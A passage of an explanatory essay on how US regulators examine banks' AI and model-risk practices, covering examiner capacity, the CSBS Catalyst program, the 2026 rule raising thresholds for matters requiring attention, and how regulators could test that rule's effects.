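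In May 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the federal credit union regulator's guidance on model risk did not give the regulator's own staff enough detail, including on AI models. The regulator also had no authority to examine the technology vendors that credit unions increasingly rely on. The Financial Stability Institute's paper on explanations also concluded that supervisors would need more training to understand what banks submit.

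State regulators get some outside expertise from an AI advisory group set up by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), whose members come from universities, the financial industry and nonprofit organizations. The members can explain a new method to examiners, but those from the industry may have an interest in how strictly examiners apply it.

CSBS also looks for examination tools through its Catalyst program. According to Starling, it identifies problems that many states share, invites technology companies to propose solutions, and chooses some of them to demonstrate their tools directly to examiners. Examiners can learn from a demonstration whether a tool suits their work, but they would have to try it on files with known faults to learn whether it finds them.

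### The dispute over limits on supervisory criticism

Examiners who find a weak validation can issue a "matter requiring attention", or MRA, which obliges the bank to correct the problem and present it to the board. A more serious finding is an unsafe or unsound practice, which can lead to enforcement.

Federal regulators set thresholds in an August 2026 rule for calling a bank's practice unsafe or unsound and for issuing a matter requiring attention (MRA). According to *FinReg Focus*, a newsletter from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, future harm must be "likely" before examiners can call a practice unsafe or unsound. The threshold for an MRA is lower so that examiners can act earlier, and an actual violation of banking law also qualifies for one. When the OCC and the FDIC proposed the rule in 2025, they tied both thresholds to material harm to a bank's finances.

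A proposal from May would also change the ratings that examiners give banks. Findings from specialty examinations, such as IT examinations, would affect the main rating only if they were financially material or pointed to meaningful compliance problems. The May issue of Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* notes that this would limit the effect of findings purely about process.

Examiners might discover that nobody tested the credit score by group. The $259,200 lost on self-employed borrowers would hardly matter at a large bank, so the examiners might be able to give only informal advice, even though the same omission could affect hundreds of the bank's other models. If the bank's rejection notices also named factors that counted in applicants' favor, that could violate the law, and the examiners might be able to issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) however small the loss.

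Supporters of this approach want examiners and banks to concentrate on serious risks. The OCC (2026) said its April guidance aimed to reduce unnecessary burden and promote risk-based examination. Campbell (2026) reported that in a July speech Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favored lighter regulation of low-risk AI. The earlier staffing estimate partly supports this view. If banks validate minor models mainly because they fear criticism of their paperwork, removing that fear could free several validators for work on AI.

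Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, accepts that federal agencies stopped short of issuing rules for AI, but thinks examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The examples above support this view for much of the work, since reruns, traced cases and questions about use need no new rule. But examiners also need the skill to apply existing tools to a language model and enough authority to get a bank to respond. One can agree with Harker about the tools and still oppose the higher thresholds.

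In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap policies that had made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. The senator warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). The OCC had said in May that AI was "significantly transforming" cyber threats to banks by making attacks faster, larger and easier to launch, but that banks can also use AI in their defense (Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026)).

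This objection is strongest where harm comes quickly. If a credit score drifts for a year, examiners have time to collect evidence, but an attacker or a faulty payment agent can cause a large loss in a day. The thresholds also become harder for examiners to meet as systems get harder to understand. A generalist may see that a bank barely tested an agent but be unable to show that material harm could follow, because the evidence would have come from the tests the bank didn't run.

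Low thresholds also have a drawback. Examiners who cannot judge a validation's quality may criticize what they can see, such as a missing signature, and banks will respond with longer files. The two sides also disagree about how banks respond to nonbinding guidance. Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically follow such documents closely. They may do so because the advice is useful or because they expect trouble if they ignore it. If they do it to avoid trouble, higher thresholds would lead them to follow the guidance less closely.

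Regulators could settle part of this dispute with their own records. Reviewers who do not know what happened next could decide which model-related MRAs from before the rule would still qualify. Regulators could then count how many of the others preceded a serious loss. A low count would be ambiguous because the banks may have avoided losses by fixing what the examiners criticized.

A better comparison would match concerns that examiners now leave as informal advice with similar ones that earlier led to an MRA. Serious losses are rare, so regulators would need about 1,100 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in the share of concerns that end in one. They could learn sooner whether banks still fix the problems. If banks corrected 90% of faults after an MRA but only 60% after informal advice, regulators could probably detect the difference with about 30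 cases of each. They would also need to record how examiners used the time they saved, because the case for higher thresholds depends on that time going to more serious risks.
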